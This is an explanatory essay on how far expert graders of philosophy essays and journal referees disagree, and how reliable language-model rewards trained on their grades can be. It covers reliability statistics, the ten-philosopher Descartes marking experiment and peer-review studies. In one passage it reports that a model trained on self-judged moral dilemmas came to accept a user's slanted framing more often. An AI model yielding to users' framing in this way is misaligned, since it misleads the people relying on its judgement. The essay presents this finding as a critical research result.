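# Disagreement among expert graders of philosophical writing and the reliability of rewards trained on their judgements

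## How an expert's grade becomes a model's reward

Expert graders of philosophy are the instructors, journal referees and other trained readers who mark or judge essays, papers and single arguments. They often disagree, and two careful readers can give the same text different marks. Students and authors have long complained about this. It now matters for training language models too, because developers can reward a model's writing with scores derived from expert grades. If the experts disagree, it isn't obvious how far to trust the reward.

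Experts first grade a set of texts, and each grade, rating or verdict is called an expert label. A developer then trains a second language model, the judge, to predict those labels, or checks that an existing model's scores come close to them. Next, the model under training writes essays, usually several on the same question, and the judge gives each one a number, which is the reward. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, then makes the model more likely to write in ways that scored well and less likely to write in ways that scored badly, and the cycle repeats. No expert needs to read these essays, so the training depends on what the judge learned from the expert labels, including any disagreements among them.

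The judge can give an essay one overall score or calculate the score from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for rubrics. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion. The reward is the combined weight of the virtues the essay has and the listed faults it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a philosophy rubric allots 5 points for answering the strongest objection, 3 for stating the opposing view fairly and 2 for avoiding false attributions. An essay that is fair and accurate but doesn't answer the objection gets (3 + 2) / 10, or 0.5.

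### Why philosophy needs a judge

Most of this is unnecessary in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the model's answer with a known one, or run its code against tests, and give the reward when the check passes. In the history given in *RubricHub* (2026), early methods trained reward models on people's comparisons of responses, checkable rewards came into use alongside them, and researchers have more recently turned to rubrics for open-ended tasks. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the vast majority of real-world tasks have no answer that a program can verify as correct.

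Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual when nobody has realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method would settle it, but people can still make progress by arguing. Most questions about ethics, free will and consciousness qualify. Because the conclusions can't be checked, they grade the arguments instead. A reader can often tell whether an objection to utilitarianism succeeds, given what its defender has already said, even though nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory.

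One item in the dataset is a mock proof that facts alone can yield a moral duty. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That is a mistake, since the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but the language model Claude Opus 4, acting as judge, gave it 0.9. If that score had been used as a reward, training would have pushed the writing model towards more critiques like it.

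Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, carried out the whole process for prose, though not for philosophy, using published writing in place of grades. They removed one section from good academic papers, had a model write the missing section, and asked judges which version was better. With no rubric, the judges picked the model's version over the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With rubrics from a standard prompt, the model's version scored higher every time. Li and colleagues then repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher on papers that the revision had not used, and made the resulting rubrics the reward. They assumed from the start that the published section was better, and the reward depends on that assumption.

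### Reliability and validity

A score can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the writing rather than from who graded it or when. Validity is the extent to which a score measures the quality its users want it to measure.

A grader who marks philosophy essays by length, one point per hundred words, is perfectly reliable, because anyone who applies the rule gets the same marks, today or next year. But the marks have almost no validity, because a long bad essay beats a short good one. Ten careful readers might instead all want to reward good argument but mark erratically, high one day and low the next, with no shared bias. A single mark from one of them is a poor guide to an essay's quality, but the average of all ten is a fairly good one. *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability* (Szafran, 2017) gives the textbook view that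 validity requires reliability. That seems right for a single mark, although the erratic readers, unlike the word-counter, are trying to measure the right thing.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use two teams of shooters to draw a similar contrast. One team's shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye, while the other team's scatter all around it. The cluster represents a shared error, which many graders make in the same direction. Averaging grades reduces scatter but not shared error.

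Language models can give consistent scores that are inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation, and they were about 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The human raters agreed almost perfectly with each other, so disagreement among them can't explain the mismatch. A model that repeats its own scores shows only a narrow kind of reliability, because a different judge might still score the same answers differently.

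In a Google DeepMind study closer to philosophy, *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model on moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote competing arguments, judged them in pairs itself, and earned reward for the winners. Its verdicts on new dilemmas became steadier. In the more ambiguous cases, reversing the order of the options changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's slanted framing somewhat more often. The three-point drop is small, but moral judgement did not improve even though reversals fell by more than half. This sort of consistency also seems easy to produce without training, since showing the untrained model four chosen examples cut reversals to 2.1%.

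Reliability figures also need careful reading because each describes one set of scores and can't be carried over to the next. Szafran studied a university where two panels of six faculty members scored student writing with the same rubric after similar training. On the five criteria that both panels used, one panel's reliability averaged 0.31 and the other's 0.75. Szafran's best guess is that a couple of outspoken members of the more reliable panel drew the rest into a productive argument about the criteria during training. The panel may have settled on a good reading of the criteria, but it could also have reached 0.75 by agreeing on a bad one.

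The university itself had reported a reliability of about 0.67 for the weaker panel. Wherever two marks clashed, it brought in a third grader and discarded the outlier before computing reliability. Szafran applied the same procedure to random numbers and got 0.64.

### The parts of a score

A standard way to think about disagreement is to treat each score as a sum of four parts:

score = consensus score + severity + particular reaction + chance on the day

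The consensus score is the average that a text would get from a very large number of graders of the same kind. Severity is a grader's tendency to mark everything higher or lower than others do. The particular reaction is the grader's response to this text apart from their general severity. For example, a generous instructor might mark an essay down because they dislike thought experiments. Chance on the day includes mood, fatigue and the effect of the essay graded just before. An essay with a consensus score of 65 might get 58 from a grader who marks everything 4 points low, takes off another 5 because they dislike its approach, and adds 2 because they are in a good mood. Sibony and Sunstein call severity "level noise", the particular reaction "pattern noise" and chance on the day "occasion noise", and think that pattern noise is in many cases the largest.

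A single grader's reliability is then the variance between texts divided by the total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variance between texts measures how much their consensus scores differ. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) uses invented figures for people who each answer several essay prompts. If we treat each essay as a separate text, the variances are 0.46 between texts, 0.02 for graders' severity, and 0.16 for their reactions to particular texts and chance combined. Separating reactions from chance would require graders to mark the same essay twice. The total is 0.64, so reliability is 0.46 / 0.64, or about 0.72.

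The same graders' marks are less reliable if the aim is to compare writers. In Brennan's figures, only 0.25 of the variance comes from differences between writers, since people do well on one prompt and badly on another, so the reliability of one mark on one essay drops to 0.25 / 0.64, or about 0.39. Reliability also falls when the essays are all about equally good, because the variance between texts shrinks while the graders' errors stay the same size.

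A grader's severity matters when a mark is interpreted on its own, as it is at a pass line. It doesn't affect the order when one grader ranks a batch, because a harsh grader is harsh to every essay in it. Severity can matter again in training data, because different graders often mark different texts. A judge that sees only the label 62 can't tell whether the essay was weak or the grader was strict.

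### Kappa and correlation

For verdicts such as pass and fail, the obvious measure is how often two graders agree. The trouble is that they would agree fairly often by luck. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 essays:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 40 | 15 |
| Grader A fails | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 70 essays, so observed agreement is 0.70. Each of them passes 55 essays and fails 45. If they handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, both would pass an essay with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and both would fail it with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.505. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was available:

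kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance is largest when graders give most essays the same verdict. If two graders each pass 95 of 100 essays and never fail the same one, they agree on 90 essays, but kappa is slightly below zero.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both measures on real labels. Its raters decided whether a language model's response broke a given rule. Pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of responses (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with people on 86.7% (kappa 0.71).

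This simple form of kappa counts every mismatch as complete disagreement, which makes little sense on a 100-point scale, where 64 and 65 are nearly the same mark. The usual measure for graded scales is correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks rise and fall exactly in step, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Yoav Cohen (not the Cohen kappa is named after) points out in *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters* (2017) that correlation is unaffected by differences in scale. If one grader always gives ten points less than another, their marks correlate perfectly even though they never match.

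If two graders share an idea of what a good essay is, Cohen's formula gives the correlation between their marks as the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Graders with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 should correlate at √0.36, or 0.6, and two equally reliable graders should correlate at their common reliability. Severity affects neither the correlation nor the reliabilities. The assumption of a shared idea is the doubtful part in philosophy. Two graders can each mark consistently but correlate poorly because they value different things, and the correlation alone can't distinguish this from carelessness. Having each of them grade the same essays again would help, because a careless grader also disagrees with their own earlier marks.

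### Three meanings of "ceiling"

Li and colleagues write that reward models trained on rankings by non-experts "inherit those annotators' ceiling". When people extend this idea to experts and say that expert disagreement limits what any judge can learn from them, they confuse at least three claims about what the "ceiling" is.

The agreement ceiling proper is that a judge cannot agree with individual experts more than the experts agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses the average kappa between human annotators, 0.801, as its benchmark for "human-level" judging, though some judges exceed that figure.

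Another claim is that disagreement limits how close a judge can come to the consensus score. Matching the consensus is different from matching an individual expert, whose score may be far from it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which compared five judges with three human raters on answers to cultural questions, shows that mixing the two targets can make judges appear to beat humans on task quality. This happens when judges are compared with the average of the three raters, but each rater is compared with the other two individually. When judges were also compared with individual raters, their correlation with a human was 0.418, below the 0.474 between humans.

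The boldest claim about a score is that it is true, meaning that the argument is sound or the essay is as good as its mark. If graders share an error, the consensus score contains it, and a judge could match the consensus exactly and still be wrong. On a contested question, where competent experts disagree and no accepted method settles the matter, it may be impossible to measure how far the score is from the truth.

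Cooper and colleagues show how easily one meaning can be taken for another. They estimate "ceiling performance" against one expert's ratings, first from how closely a second expert matched them, and then from how closely the group's average after discussion did. For the second estimate, they treat the group's average as an approximation of ground truth. This working assumption is reasonable, but evidence about agreement doesn't establish it. The following sections test the three claims separately.

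## How far instructors agree when they grade philosophy and humanities essays

### Ten philosophers and one essay on Descartes

In 2008 the magazine Times Higher Education asked ten academics in British philosophy departments to mark the same first-year essay. The question was how successful Descartes' arguments for the "real distinction" of mind from body are, and which deserves the most weight. The graders knew that the essay made up half the assessment of a first-year module. They didn't know what the course had taught, and each applied their own department's general standards. Attwood (2008) reported the marks and comments in *Judgment calls*. In British universities 70 and above is normally a first, 60 to 69 an upper second and 50 to 59 a lower second.

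| Grader | Mark | Praise | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | Clear account of Descartes, reasonable objections | Second half crams in criticisms without using them |
| 2 | 58 | Well organised, a fair amount of reading | Some arguments too thin, one claim merely asserted |
| 3 | 53 | Reasonably well informed | Reports arguments instead of making them |
| 4 | 0 | None | Extensive paraphrase, poor referencing |
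| 5 | 56 | Relatively well written, clear plan | Some arguments not thought through |
| 6 | 60 | Understands the main points | Little independent evaluation |
| 7 | 60 | Useful analysis at the start | Final third repeats itself, conclusions lack support |
| 8 | 66 | Explains Descartes nicely, picks out things many students miss | Criticisms get one sentence each |
| 9 | 60 | Well structured, mature in tone | Often states Descartes' claims inaccurately |
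| 10 | 17/20 | Interesting use of the literature | Logical structure of the arguments unclear |

Grader 10's 17/20 would scale to 85, a very high first, but the grader called the essay a good upper second, so it makes more sense to leave that mark out of the calculations than to convert it. Without that mark and the zero, the remaining eight marks average 59.5, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 4.0. Including the zero lowers the average to about 53 and raises the standard deviation to about 20.

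Grader 4, who gave the zero, was the only one who noticed that the student had paraphrased extensively from a common textbook, John Cottingham's *Descartes*. Grader 1 worried about a quotation from an essay bank but missed the paraphrasing. George MacDonald Ross, a philosopher at Leeds, called the zero "an astute bit of marking" and found that plagiarism-detection software would also have missed the problem. The zero may therefore have been the best-informed of the ten marks. A rule that discards outliers, like the one at the university Szafran studied, would have excluded it. Averaging would have produced a 53, which is too high if the essay is plagiarised and too low if it isn't.

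Attwood then showed the graders the student's passages next to Cottingham's, and they still disagreed. Grader 9 thought zero was correct under their own university's definition of plagiarism. Grader 5 thought it too harsh for a first-year student who had understood the material and given the reference. Most of the graders had at first overlooked a fact, and pointing it out corrected the oversight. The remaining disagreement was about the rule, and further inspection of the essay could not settle it.

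The graders only partly agreed about the essay's strengths and weaknesses, though several found the results reassuring and one saw a "robust consensus". Nearly all of them complained that the student brings up arguments without developing them. But graders 8 and 9 nearly contradicted each other on whether the student had explained Descartes well, even though their marks are only six points apart. The three marks of 60 also rest on different complaints. Margaret Price, an assessment researcher whom Attwood consulted, suspected that the graders had reached similar marks for different reasons. If these marks were used as expert labels to train a judge, the three 60s would count as perfect agreement, and a judge trained only on the numbers could not learn which faults had lowered the marks.

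How closely the graders seem to agree also depends on the scale. Their eight marks lie within 13 points of each other. But with grader 10's verdict included, six graders put the essay in the upper second class and three in the lower second, so two of these nine graders picked at random would agree on the class only half the time. This is partly because the essay sits on the boundary between the two classes. Most graders would put an essay in the same class if its marks were equally scattered around a consensus score of 65.

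The conditions were harsher than normal in some ways. A real essay would have gone through second marking or moderation, and several graders said that knowing more about the course might have changed their mark by as much as 10 per cent. Ross was surprised that the marks weren't further apart, since the graders received no detailed criteria. According to Price, studies in other disciplines have generally found more variation.

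### Why one essay gives no reliability figure

The experiment shows roughly how much philosophers' grades for one essay vary. Whether that variation is large depends on how much essays differ from each other, so a single essay isn't enough to calculate reliability.

Suppose that the consensus scores of first-year essays have a standard deviation of 7 points. The variance between texts is then 49, differences between graders add 4.0 squared, or 16, and the reliability of a single mark is 49 / 65, or about 0.75. This is respectable, but it depends on the assumed 7. With the same graders, a standard deviation of 4 would give a reliability of 0.50, and a standard deviation of 10 would give 0.86. If the zero is kept in and the standard deviation is 7, the reliability falls to about 0.11.

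Eight marks are also too few to estimate the graders' scatter precisely. If marks follow a normal distribution, the usual 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2.6 to 8.1 points. Even if we assume the 7 is correct, the reliability could be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.88.

A single essay can't separate a grader's severity from their reaction to that essay either. Grader 8, who gave the highest mark, said they use more of the marking range than their colleagues, so they can be generous to a decent essay but also give much lower marks to a weak one. The high mark could also mean that grader 8 is lenient in general. The grader's explanation doesn't fit well into the four-part sum for a score, where severity moves every mark by the same amount. Testing it would require grader 8's marks on at least one more essay, preferably a bad one.

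### History, English and school examinations

The larger studies cover other subjects, mainly history, English and general composition. None of them had philosophers grading philosophy, so they apply to philosophy only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because an essay on the causes of a war and an essay on free will both defend a thesis in prose, and neither has an answer key. But historians can check claims against documents in a way that philosophers mostly can't, and it's hard to say how much this affects grading.

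In the closest parallel to the Descartes experiment, Read, Francis and Robson (2005, *Gender, 'bias', assessment and feedback*) gave two undergraduate history essays to 50 historians at universities in England and Wales. The historians varied considerably in the degree class they awarded and in what they praised and criticised. Read and colleagues took this as support for the view that the reader constructs an essay's quality and that nobody can determine it objectively.

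I think the variation is real, but it doesn't get them that far.

Fifty people guessing the length of a table by eye would also disagree, even though the table has a definite length. The historians' marks would support the stronger view only if they had no shared pattern, and two essays are too few to tell whether they do.

Graham Gibbs, who has studied university teaching for decades, gives a bleaker summary in *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024). He recalls a review by Roy Cox from more than 40 years ago, which found that in some studies the grader accounted for more of the variance in marks than the student did. If so, the reliability of a single mark in those studies was below 0.5, even before counting chance on the day. In Gibbs's own studies, most final-year project reports received marks that differed by one or two degree classes.

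England's exams regulator, Ofqual, has much more data. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, analysed about 16.4 million marks from the summer of 2017 in 19 school subjects. Nearly all of them came from a monitoring procedure in which senior examiners agree on a "definitive" mark for an answer, and an ordinary examiner then marks the same answer in a normal batch without knowing that it is a test. Rhead and colleagues used the differences between the two marks to estimate the chance that a candidate receives the grade that the definitive marks would have produced. It ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification.

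The figure of 0.52 depends on the width of the grades, so it isn't a reliability coefficient. When grade boundaries are close together, a small difference in marks changes more candidates' grades. The figure also describes a whole qualification, in which errors on many separate answers partly cancel out. The chance of a definitive grade was lower for individual papers, and a single essay gives errors even less chance to cancel out. Unlike the ten philosophers, these examiners work from a mark scheme, and their boards can retrain or stop anyone who strays too far from the definitive marks.

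An earlier Ofqual study, summarised in Tes' *Markers disagree with 'correct' grades on half of English literature exam papers*, found that the average chance of receiving the expected grade was just over 50% in English literature, about 85% in physics and about 95% in French. Agreement therefore doesn't divide neatly between arts and sciences. The figure for French is probably high because much of the exam has right and wrong answers. If so, agreement on philosophy essays should be low, as it is in English literature.

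*1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, calculates that of every 100 candidates who take A levels in English language, English literature and history, about 20 get the right grade in all three. For mathematics, further mathematics and physics, about 81 do. If errors in the three subjects are independent, the chance of getting the right grade in each subject is roughly 58% in the first group and 93% in the second.

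"Right" here means "the same as the senior examiners' grade", so the word overstates what the data show. Rhead and colleagues accept that some answers may deserve more than one legitimate mark. The exam boards record only one definitive mark, so a defensible alternative counts as an error, and the true share of legitimate grades would be somewhat higher than the share counted as right. They also accept that the definitive mark may be mistaken when most examiners agree on a different one. A developer who checks a judge against a single senior expert's labels has the same problem. A mismatch could mean that the judge is wrong, that the expert is wrong, or that both scores are defensible.

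### What happens when nobody coordinates the graders

In the classic early study, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton deliberately let their 53 readers grade by their own standards. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They graded 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability on a nine-grade scale. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

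That last, often quoted figure makes the disagreement look worse than it was, because the gap between the highest and lowest mark grows with the number of graders, even if none of them becomes less careful. The eight philosophers' marks for the Descartes essay spanned 13 points, and we would expect marks from 53 philosophers with the same scatter to span about 18. The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a better summary. If the readers were equally reliable and shared an idea of good writing, 0.31 would also be the reliability of a single grade, so less than a third of the variance in grades would come from differences between the papers.

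The graders only partly agreed on what makes writing good. Diederich and colleagues used factor analysis, a technique that looks for groups of graders whose marks rise and fall together, and found five "schools of thought" alongside a substantial core of agreement on general merit. More than half of the variability in marks was random or peculiar to one reader. The average grade therefore reflected some shared judgement of merit, but a single reader's grade was a poor guide to it.

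The figure of 0.31 isn't necessarily too low for academics just because the readers came from different professions. A shared profession wasn't enough to produce a shared standard, as readers in each field, such as lawyers, agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. This may be because the English teachers were steadier graders, and anyone's marks tend to correlate better with a steady grader's than with an erratic one's.

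### Graders who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement between graders comes from inconsistency within each of them. Grader 4 in the Descartes experiment told Attwood that an essay might start out as a 63, slip to a 58, then have a paragraph worth a 70, and that the grader has to combine those feelings into one mark at the end. By the 25th essay, grader 4 may be wondering whether it is a lower second or a first.

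The direct way to measure how consistent graders are with themselves is to have them grade the same essays twice, but few researchers do. Cohen cites a review of 75 studies in which only seven reported this consistency. Regrading costs money, and graders who remember their first marks will seem more consistent than they are.

Cohen's alternative needs only one round of grading, by at least three people. It runs the square-root formula for correlations backwards, to get from correlations to reliabilities. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. Three graders give three correlations and three unknowns, and the algebra then works out:

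reliability of A = (correlation of A with B × correlation of A with C) / correlation of B with C

If A correlates well with both B and C, but B and C correlate poorly with each other, A is probably not the erratic one.

Cohen applied this to 13 well-trained graders who had each marked the same 250 essays from an Israeli university admissions test, on a scale from 2 to 12. Graders 6 and 13 correlated at 0.72, graders 6 and 8 at 0.46, and graders 8 and 13 at 0.48. This trio alone gives grader 6 a reliability of 0.72 × 0.46 / 0.48, or 0.69, and grader 8 a reliability of 0.46 × 0.48 / 0.72, or 0.31. Cohen averaged each grader's estimates over every trio that included them, and the results ranged from 0.37 for grader 8 to 0.70 for grader 13. The average correlation between graders was 0.54, well above the 0.31 in the 1961 study, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap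 to training alone.

Averaging each grader's correlations with their colleagues would have given a narrower range, from 0.45 to 0.61, because comparison with steadier colleagues raises an erratic grader's average, while comparison with erratic colleagues lowers a steady grader's. Cohen also tested the method on 15 simulated graders with known reliabilities, and it recovered them almost exactly.

The weak point is still the assumption that graders share an idea of a good essay, and Cohen's own data suggest that they didn't quite. After correcting for inconsistency, Cohen found two loose groups of graders, with grader 8 outside both. Grader 8's low figure may therefore come from unusual criteria and not from carelessness. If any two graders' underlying standards correlate at 0.8 instead of 1, the estimates have to be divided by 0.8, and grader 6's figure of 0.69 becomes 0.86. Among philosophers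 with sharply different ideas of good work, the method would make graders who apply their own standards consistently look careless.

Even these trained graders used the scale differently. The harshest gave an average mark of 5.80 and the most lenient 7.54. That gap (1.74) is larger than the standard deviation of the essays' average marks (1.42). One grader's marks were also spread almost twice as widely as another's, which is the habit that grader 8 in the Descartes experiment described.

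### What the criteria ask for

Graders have to interpret the written criteria that are meant to reduce their disagreement. Jonas Pfister, a philosophy teacher in Bern, examines the difficulties this raises in *Evaluation and Grading of Philosophy Essays at the International Philosophy Olympiad*. Contestants in this essay competition for secondary school students have four hours to write on one of four quotations or questions. Jurors then grade the essays from 1 to 10 on relevance to the topic, philosophical understanding, persuasive power of argumentation, coherence and originality. Pfister reports no measurements of how far jurors agree, but the analysis shows how two conscientious jurors could grade the same essay differently.

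Originality is hard to judge because jurors generally don't know which courses a student has taken. A student who has never studied epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and who invents a radical scepticism during the exam has done something impressive, but another student may write the same pages from memory of a course. Jurors have to guess which happened, and their guesses will differ. They may also disagree about whether originality requires a new solution to the problem. Pfister thinks it should only require students to develop their own thoughts instead of repeating a textbook.

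Jurors can interpret "persuasive power" in at least two ways. They can ask whether the essay persuades, or whether its argument is valid and starts from premises that someone could reasonably hold. An argument that passes the second test can still fail to persuade a juror who rejects a premise, and a bad argument can persuade through rhetoric. Pfister wants to drop "persuasive" for this reason. Coherence could refer to the essay's structure, its use of terms or the consistency of its claims. Philosophical understanding seems to cause the most disagreement, because it depends on what each juror takes philosophy to be.

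The competition's statutes don't fix weights for the five criteria, so two jurors could give an essay the same marks on every criterion and still grade it differently. If both give it 9 for understanding and 5 for originality, the juror who weights originality more and understanding less will arrive at a lower total. Under equal weighting, an essay with real understanding and no original viewpoint can tie with an original essay that shows no understanding, which Pfister considers the wrong result.

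Pfister proposes defining the criteria more narrowly and fixing their weights. Jurors would still disagree, as he admits, but about fewer things. That seems right, although narrow criteria can also lead graders to agree on the wrong thing, as when they all mark by length.

### Pryor's claim that philosophers agree about arguments

Many philosophers would dispute the picture so far. Jim Pryor, whose advice to students is widely used, writes in *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper* that graders may disagree about the correct conclusion, but "we will have no trouble agreeing about whether you do a good job" of arguing for a conclusion. Pfister quotes the passage with approval. If this is true in general, disagreement about free will or the mind needn't make grades unreliable, because graders can set the conclusion aside and mark the argument.

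Pryor was telling students on a course how they would be graded, and "we" seems to mean Pryor and the teaching assistants. People who teach the same readings and discuss the same essays probably do agree fairly well. Sue Bloxham, a researcher on assessment, told Attwood that two tutors in one department might find it relatively easy to agree on a grade, and that the variation between groups of tutors deserves more attention. Most of the ten philosophers also believed their marks are normally close to their colleagues'. None of this is a measurement, and a developer who collects labels from philosophers at many universities can't assume they will agree as closely as the staff of one course.

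Setting the conclusion aside is also harder than Pryor's remark suggests. An essay might defend dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct, from the premise that whatever we can clearly conceive is possible. Two graders can agree that the argument is valid and clearly laid out. But if one finds the premise plausible and the other thinks philosophers refuted it long ago, they will disagree about how good the argument is, even though neither is grading the conclusion. Pfister also cites James Campbell, who lists four criteria that philosophers use in practice, consciously or not. The first is whether the student agrees with the grader or at least reaches a sensible conclusion.

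The Descartes marks partly fit Pryor's claim, since the graders largely agreed that the student hadn't developed the arguments. But the marks are a poor test of it, because a mark for a whole essay also reflects referencing, prose and coverage, and the largest disagreement was about plagiarism. Testing the claim properly would mean asking philosophers to rate the argument alone, as Cooper and colleagues did with single critiques.

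## How far referees agree about philosophy papers

In the fields that researchers have measured, journal referees mostly don't agree with each other more than instructors do, even though referees are specialists and usually read one paper closely instead of marking a stack of essays.

Research on peer review has largely left out philosophy. One survey of the editors of 25 general philosophy journals drew 17 replies, but measuring agreement requires pairs of referees' verdicts on the same papers. The best available evidence combines one philosophy journal's records with better measurements from other fields.

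### What one journal's records can show

Jonathan Weisberg, a managing editor of the philosophy journal Ergo, used its records in 2017 to check whether male and female referees differ in severity. According to Daily Nous' *Does Referee Gender Make a Difference?*, women recommended rejection or major revisions more often than men did, and acceptance or minor revisions less often. Chance could easily have produced the difference. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if men and women are equally severe, was 0.31. Grouping the two harsher verdicts together and the two milder ones together lowered it to 0.09, still above the usual threshold of 0.05, and two other groupings gave 0.37 and 0.39. Weisberg called this a null result and warned against choosing a grouping after seeing the numbers.

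Ergo's referees may still differ in severity. Men and women could have the same average even if both groups include some people who reject nearly everything and others who rarely reject anything. Tom Hurka, a former journal editor, suggested to Weisberg that younger referees are tougher, and Weisberg wanted to test that too.

In 5,881 reviews of 2,264 manuscripts at a general medical journal, differences between reviewers accounted for about 23% of the variation in recommendations to reject, and differences between manuscripts for about 17%. Knowing who wrote a review therefore helped predict its recommendation at least as much as knowing which manuscript it was about. If philosophy referees are similar, a developer who wants to use their verdicts as expert labels needs to know which verdicts came from the same referee, in order to adjust for how severe each referee is. Journals that keep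 referees anonymous may not release that information.

Referees can't easily tell how severe they are. In Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They’re Reviewing* (2023), the philosopher Richard Chappell says that referees "systematically overweight (often idiosyncratic) judgments about whether the argument is successful". In the comments, a reader applied this to a referee who had apparently rejected almost all of about 50 papers, and suggested that other people might not see the referee's "obvious objections". The referee replied that discussions with colleagues and other referees' reports had regularly confirmed the rejections. The reader and the referee could both be right, because colleagues with similar training may find the same objections obvious.

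Agreement is also hard to calculate from a journal's records, because many second verdicts are missing. Under Ergo's *Peer Review Policy*, one negative report can end the review. The two graders in the first section agreed on 70 of 100 essays and had a kappa of 0.39. Suppose they are referees, and the editor consults B only about the 55 papers that A passed. B passes 40 of those, so they agree on 73% of the papers that both have read. But because A passed all 55, the agreement expected by chance is also 73%, and kappa falls to zero even though neither referee's opinions have changed. Editors who consult both referees at once will lose fewer verdicts, but the missing ones will still come mainly from papers that somebody disliked.

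The meaning of a verdict can change when a journal changes its options. Daily Nous' *Ergo Eliminates “Major Revisions” Option for Editors and Referees* (2024) reports that Ergo now allows only "accept", "reject" and "minor revisions". Ben Bradley, one of its managing editors, explained that the journal will reject even very promising papers if they need a lot of work. Such papers therefore get the same verdict as hopeless ones. Two referees who would once have split between "reject" and "major revisions" now appear to agree, and a developer who pools old and new verdicts would be mixing two scales.

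### Measurements from other fields

The main comparison is *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), which combined 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of one referee's rating was 0.34 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.40), close to the 0.31 for the readers whom Diederich and colleagues left to grade by their own standards. For verdicts, the average kappa was 0.17. If two referees each recommend half of the papers they read, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, and with a kappa of 0.17 they would agree on only about 59%.

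The average of 0.34 could be too high or too low. Larger studies found less agreement, perhaps because small studies with unimpressive results tend to go unpublished. When Bornmann and colleagues assumed that every study was estimating the same reliability, which gives large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23. But they also lowered the average by squaring ordinary correlations between referees before combining them with the other measures. The correlation between two equally reliable referees is already an estimate of their reliability, so squaring it turns a reliability of 0.5 into 0.25. This affects only nine of the 44 coefficients, so correcting it would probably raise the average only slightly.

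The subject categories in that analysis are economics and law, the natural sciences, the medical sciences and the social sciences, none of which covers the humanities.

Conferences have produced similar results. *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (2025) gives a correlation of 0.36 between pairs of referees' scores at ICLR 2023, a large machine-learning conference, and 0.16 at CCN, a smaller, community-reviewed conference on computational neuroscience. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

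Data from research funders come closer to philosophy, because some funders support every discipline. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) lists single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.17 at Australia's research council and 0.26 at Austria's science fund. But these figures pool the humanities with the sciences, so philosophers could agree much more or much less than the average.

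Nearly all of these numbers describe overall ratings or verdicts, which combine judgements about whether a paper is right, whether it matters and whether it is new. Thelwall and Hołyst, in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, point out that no earlier study had tested whether journal reviewers can assess those three things well. For theoretical physics, they compared reviewers' separate scores at the journal SciPost Physics with scores from Italy's national research assessment. Theoretical physics is a useful comparison because its papers, like most philosophy papers, rest more on arguments than on new data. Philosophy could use a study of the same design.

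### Why agreement looks lower than it is

Referees with similar judgement can still show little agreement, because they mostly see papers that somebody has already selected. Erosheva and colleagues describe a mock review of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded. The estimated reliability was zero, with an interval reaching up to 0.14, and later writers cited this as evidence of "complete arbitrariness" in peer review. But all 25 proposals came from roughly the top 18% of applications, so there was little difference in quality for the reviewers to agree about.

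Erosheva and colleagues showed how much this matters using two sets of scores that covered complete ranges of proposals. Reliability was above 0.6 in both, but estimates of zero became quite likely when they kept only a subset of the best proposals. A reliability of 0.6 would be high for one reviewer, but if it describes the average of about three reviewers' scores, the reliability of one score is only about 0.33. Either way, the mock review can't show that reviewers are unable to tell good proposals from bad ones.

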